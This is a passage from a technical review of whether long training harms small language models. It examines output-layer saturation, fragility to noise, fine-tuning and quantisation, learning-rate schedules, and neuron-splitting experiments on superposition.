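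Their experiments give stronger evidence of harm. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the number of independent dimensions in the output layer. The model with 4,096 dimensions reached the final loss of the model with 32 after about a sixteenth of the training text. In another test, a model had to learn that each sequence repeats a single symbol. It learned this easily with a vocabulary of 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate they tried, although each symbol appeared about 300 times on average.

 

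A rule this simple takes hardly any storage, so a shortage of capacity doesn't explain the failure. Godey and Artzi also found that the share of the correction lost at the output layer stayed nearly constant throughout OLMo 2 1B's training, so this loss of signal can't by itself explain a decline that begins late. To ease both problems, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) proposes a second route for predictions and corrections.

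Not every small model saturates. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) compares two 14M-parameter models trained under the same conditions, one with Pythia's design and one with OLMo's. Only the model with Pythia's design got worse late in training. In another OLMo run, the effective rank of the output layer fell substantially, though more gradually than in Pythia, and the loss did not rise. The 150M-parameter model that Sardana and colleagues trained to 10,000 tokens per parameter also kept improving. Saturation therefore seems to depend on design and training recipe as well as size, and it is poor evidence that small models in general run out of capacity.

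### A run to 200,000 tokens per parameter

*Extreme Overtraining in Tiny Language Models*, a 2026 post by the hobbyist Banaxi, describes an experiment that goes much further than any of these, with a model of 0.9 million parameters and a training target of 200 billion tokens. According to a third-party summary of the post, the model's combined benchmark score peaked at 4.55 after 20 billion tokens (about 22,000 per parameter) and had fallen to 3.31 by 180 billion (200,000 per parameter). A separate model with the same design, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, scored at about chance.

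The token counts overstate the amount of text. Banaxi-Tech describes the model as having a vocabulary of only 384 entries, so most tokens can stand for little more than a character. If a token averages one or two characters, compared with about four in an ordinary vocabulary, the peak equals roughly 5,500 to 11,000 ordinary tokens per parameter.

The softmax bottleneck is also unlikely to have caused the decline. The model's final state has 96 dimensions, a quarter of its vocabulary size, whereas the widest output layer that Godey and Artzi tested had about a twelfth as many dimensions as vocabulary tokens.

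The share of synthetic text in the training data rose from 20 to 40 per cent halfway through the run. That change can't have caused the peak at 20 billion tokens, but it may have contributed to the lower score at 180 billion. The short comparison run used 30 per cent synthetic text, so it isn't an exact control. Chance also matters with scores this low, because the highest-scoring of many noisy checkpoints will tend to look better than it is, which makes later ones seem to have declined.

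## Does longer training make small models more fragile?

Longer training often makes small models more fragile, meaning that the same change to their weights raises their loss more. This could be a sign of denser packing, but other causes have better support. Much of the damage from quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, depends on how developers lower the learning rate during training. In controlled experiments, damage from fine-tuning also grows with longer training, but a simple theory reproduces that growth in a network where no features overlap.

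### What the pattern of damage could show

If longer training packs heuristics more densely, a small change to the weights should disturb many unrelated heuristics. Damage to a shared mechanism should instead affect performance on the related inputs that rely on it. Average loss could rise in both cases, so a rise alone can't distinguish them.

Researchers could distinguish shared mechanisms from packed heuristics by checking which errors occur together. Suppose they make 1,000 copies of a model, add different random noise to the weights of each, and find that 100 copies fail to continue *March* and 100 fail to continue *seven*. If the failures are unrelated, about 10 copies should make both errors. If both items depend on one operation and the noise broke it, nearly all the copies that fail on *March* should also fail on *seven*. With packed heuristics, the copies that fail on *March* should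 tend to fail on whatever happens to overlap with it, such as the capital of Peru.

A model can also become more fragile simply because it has learned more. For example, noise can't erase the capital of Peru from a model that never learned it. The main studies of fragility measure average loss and benchmark scores, so they show how much performance drops but not which errors occur together.

### Fine-tuning after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

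Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, the predecessor of OLMo 2 1B, on the same instructions and replies, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints scored higher. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 per cent lower than the one from 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, where a larger model judges replies against those of a reference model, and about 2 per cent lower on a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was no better than the one from 1.5 trillion.

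The researchers use the term catastrophic overtraining for cases where pretraining beyond some number of tokens makes a model worse after a later modification. It appeared on some tasks but not others. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, more pretraining kept improving its scores on images but lowered its scores on some text benchmarks.

Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. In OLMo-1B, the decline began at around 2,500 tokens per parameter. If this ratio determines when the decline starts, a 7B model would need over 17 trillion tokens to show it.

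The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoint had a lower learning rate as well as more training tokens. Springer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and trained smaller models to avoid it.

### Adding noise to small models

The controlled runs trained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. For the 30M model, that is about 130 to 4,300 tokens per parameter by the paper's count, which excludes embeddings. Each run had its own cosine schedule, which lowered the learning rate to zero by the end.

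Springer and colleagues then added random noise to every weight. They scaled the noise in each layer to the initial size of that layer's weights, so models trained on different numbers of tokens received the same amount. They measured the damage in perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The same noise raised perplexity more in models with more pretraining. At first, the gains from training outweighed this growing sensitivity, so the noisy models still improved. With further training they got worse, and the decline started earlier when the noise was stronger. Measuring perplexity instead of loss can't explain the trend, because if noise added the same amount to every model's loss, perplexity would rise less in the better models, which start from a lower value.

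Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. At a given rate, the weights moved roughly the same distance however long the model had been pretrained, but models pretrained for longer lost more of their ability to predict web text.

When the researchers instead chose the best learning rate for each new task, the results varied across the six datasets shown for the 30M model. With enough pretraining, fine-tuning on four of them left the model worse at predicting web text, and fine-tuning on two left it worse at the new task itself. Neither ability got worse with one dataset of questions about social situations. A lower learning rate can limit the damage, but it also limits how much the model learns from fine-tuning.

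### How fragility can grow without packing

Springer and colleagues explain the growing sensitivity with a network simple enough to analyse exactly. It has two layers, each of which multiplies its input by a d × d weight matrix. The task consists of d features of different strengths, which the network learns one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ reduces the loss by σ².

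Now add noise with variance γ² to every weight. The weights of each layer amplify the noise in the other, and they grow with every feature the network learns. Each new feature therefore adds 2dγ²σ to the expected loss. For the noisy network, the net effect of learning one more feature is

change in loss = 2dγ²σ − σ²

Learning the feature helps only if σ is greater than 2dγ². With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this threshold is 0.5.

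| Strength of the feature | Loss removed by learning it | Loss added through noise | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | +0.06 |

The network learns its weakest features last, so it eventually learns some that hurt the noisy version more than they help it. With stronger noise, a feature must be stronger to help more than it hurts, so further training starts to harm the noisy version earlier, as it did in the small language models.

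The theory similarly models fine-tuning as a new task that uses the same features at different strengths. A feature the network hasn't learned stays at zero during fine-tuning, so it leaves the loss on the original task unchanged. A learned feature moves from its old strength σ to its new strength σ_new, which adds about (σ_new − σ)² to that loss. If the new strength is more than twice the old one, this increase exceeds the σ² reduction in loss that came from learning the feature.

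The features in this network lie at right angles and never outnumber its dimensions, so none are in superposition, yet the network becomes more fragile as it learns. Language models have features in superposition, so packing may add to their fragility, but the trend in the noise test could arise without it.

### Small models after fine-tuning

Fragility doesn't necessarily make long training a bad choice. In the test-time scaling study by Roberts and colleagues, small overtrained models still did best after fine-tuning when every model had the same compute per use. On SciQ, the best overtrained model had 149 million parameters and correctly answered 56.1 per cent of questions in at least one attempt. The best model from the compute-optimal group reached 29.0 per cent, but this was again the undertrained 901-million-parameter model.

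After fine-tuning only on the answers, instead of on questions and answers together, the best model from the compute-optimal group (347 million parameters, about 35 tokens per parameter) scored 57.6 per cent, while an overtrained model with 84 million parameters scored 66.8 per cent.

The case for long training is slightly weaker after fine-tuning, which Roberts and colleagues consider consistent with the findings on OLMo-1B. But they tested the models only on the tasks used for fine-tuning, so they would have missed any forgetting of other things. They also compared models of different sizes, which helps in deciding whether to train a small model for longer but doesn't show whether a given model becomes more fragile as its training continues.

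### Rounding the weights

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a few values, 16 with 4 bits or 8 with 3 bits. Small groups of weights usually share a scale, which sets how far apart those values are. Rounding changes almost every weight slightly, much as noise does. The studies below mainly use GPTQ, which rounds the weights so that each layer's output on sample text stays close to the original.

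Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models of 30 to 220 million non-embedding parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantised them. The added loss followed

added loss = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight, and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponents a and b were similar, so the damage depended mainly on tokens per parameter. At the highest ratios and lowest precision, further training increased this damage by more than it lowered the original loss, so the quantised model got worse.

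Kumar and colleagues suggest, as an intuition for this result, that longer training compresses more information into the weights, so the same disturbance does more harm. This would be equally true whether the model had packed its heuristics more densely or had merged them and filled the freed space with something new. There is also a hard limit at 3 bits, because a 3-bit weight can't hold more than 3 bits of information, ignoring the shared scales. The models that Morris and colleagues filled with random text stored about 3.5 bits per 16-bit parameter. A model that full would have to lose some information at 3 bits, however it organised its knowledge.

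*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar trend in Pythia models of 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Its fitted law is

added loss = 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50)

Doubling the training tokens raises the damage by about 44 per cent, and doubling the parameters lowers it by about 15 per cent. Since the exponents for tokens and parameters differ in size, the damage can't depend on tokens per parameter alone. A model ten times larger, trained at the same ratio, would have about twice the damage.

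The paper's explanation is that the weights change a lot between checkpoints early in training, so a small rounding error stays within the range of their recent changes. Later they barely move, and rounding pushes them outside that range. But the learning rate also controls how far the weights move, and Pythia's learning rate was falling, so comparing these checkpoints can't separate the effect of the learning rate from that of more tokens.

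### When the learning rate falls

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) separated the effect of longer training from that of lowering the learning rate by using models with a different learning-rate schedule (*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*). SmolLM3's developers kept the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens, or 3,300 per parameter, and lowered it only at the end. After an early rise, the damage from 4-bit quantisation stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell.

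The packing account doesn't easily explain why the harm from rounding the weights stayed level for so long. If the model had kept adding heuristics to the same weights, that harm should have grown steadily. Packing might have reached its limit early in the run, but that wouldn't explain the sudden rise at the end.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a 160M model at a constant learning rate and made copies at several points, lowering the learning rate in each copy before quantising it. Quantisation did similar damage to the copies, which had trained on between 12 and 100 billion tokens, or 75 to 625 per parameter.

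The researchers then repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment. With a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate over most of the run, the damage from quantisation again grew with the number of training tokens. When the learning rate was held constant and decayed only late in the run, the damage grew more slowly in a 70M model and did not grow in a 160M model. This schedule can also give a lower loss before quantisation, so the extra robustness did not require a worse model.

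Other comparisons also suggest that fragility depends on how a model is trained. Among 160M-parameter models with the same training data and similar loss, the one with the higher peak learning rate degraded less when quantised. If fragility depended only on how much a model had learned, these models should have been about equally fragile. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from the constant-rate phase also reduced the damage from quantisation. The averaged model was worse at full precision than copies trained to the end of learning-rate decay, but better than all of them at 3 bits.

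Curvature offers a possible explanation. It measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. For small random noise with variance λ², the expected damage is about

½ · λ² · (sum of the curvatures in all directions)

In the 160M model, this sum stayed roughly level while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly when the learning rate fell. It closely tracked the damage from quantisation, but that doesn't prove that curvature caused the damage. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, stronger noise and fine-tuning both did considerably more harm than the curvature at the starting point predicted.

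The learning-rate schedule may explain some of the sensitivity in their controlled runs. Every run ended at a learning rate of zero, but a cosine run that is ten times longer also spends ten times as many steps at low learning rates. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw quantisation damage grow with a cosine schedule and largely stop growing with a constant rate and a late decay. Repeating the noise and fine-tuning tests with the second schedule would show how much of the sensitivity comes from the schedule.

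The learning-rate explanation is compatible with one kind of packing, in which a model stores information in small differences in individual weights. At a high learning rate, each update changes the weights so much that it could erase this information. Once the rate falls, the model could retain it, but rounding the weights would then destroy it. This kind of packing is distinct from overlap between features, and it would depend more on how training ends than on the number of tokens.

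### Spreading the same weights over more neurons

A direct way to test whether overlap does harm is to reduce it and see if the network improves. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* by splitting each neuron into several, dividing its input connections among them, and removing the smallest weights to keep the number of non-zero weights the same. Features that had shared a neuron could then use separate ones.

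Their simplest task has 32 inputs in eight groups of four, and the right answer is "yes" if all four inputs in any group are on. A network with eight neurons got 78.7 per cent of the answers right. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised this to 88.7 per cent, and splitting them so that each group's inputs stayed together raised it to 99.4 per cent.

Even a random split can help, because it reduces collisions between groups. Two groups can collide in a neuron only if that neuron receives all eight of their inputs. After a random split in two, each half has about a (1/2)⁸ chance of receiving them all, and there are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about 128. But a random split can also break up a group. In this task, it would leave about two groups in five without any neuron that receives all four of the group's inputs, which may be why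 the random split did worse than the informed one.

Kong and colleagues also found gains on image classification, which were largest in narrow networks and shrank as the networks became wider. When they increased the number of image classes along with the width, the gains shrank less, as expected if the benefit depends on how many features compete for each neuron. A control with the same numbers of neurons and weights, but without separate inputs for the split neurons, generally did worse, so extra neurons alone don't explain the improvement.

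This is good evidence that interference can lower accuracy when neurons are scarce. But the networks were small, none were transformers, and the experiments did not vary the length of pretraining. The results don't show whether overtraining increases interference, or whether interference makes a language model more sensitive to noise.

### How much of the fragility could be packing?

In these experiments, packing could explain only a small part of the increase in quantisation damage with longer training. Changing the learning-rate schedule eliminated the increase in the 160M model but left some of it in the 70M model, where the same number of tokens puts more pressure on capacity. Packing could explain the remaining increase, but so could additional weak features or an effect of the schedule that the late learning-rate decay did not remove.

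Denser packing of heuristics could explain more of the fragility to fine-tuning and random noise, because Springer and colleagues' controlled runs don't separate packing from the other causes. The decline in OLMo-1B is even weaker evidence, since its learning rate changed between the checkpoints.

A better test would compare copies of one small language model trained on 20, 200 and 2,000 tokens per parameter, with the learning rate lowered in the same way for each before testing. Researchers could add noise to each copy many times and record which errors occur together, using only items that all three copies get right without noise. If longer training had packed heuristics more densely, noise should cause more errors in the longer-trained copies, and unrelated items should fail together. Splitting the neurons in each copy and training it a little more should then reduce the errors most in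 the longest-trained copy.
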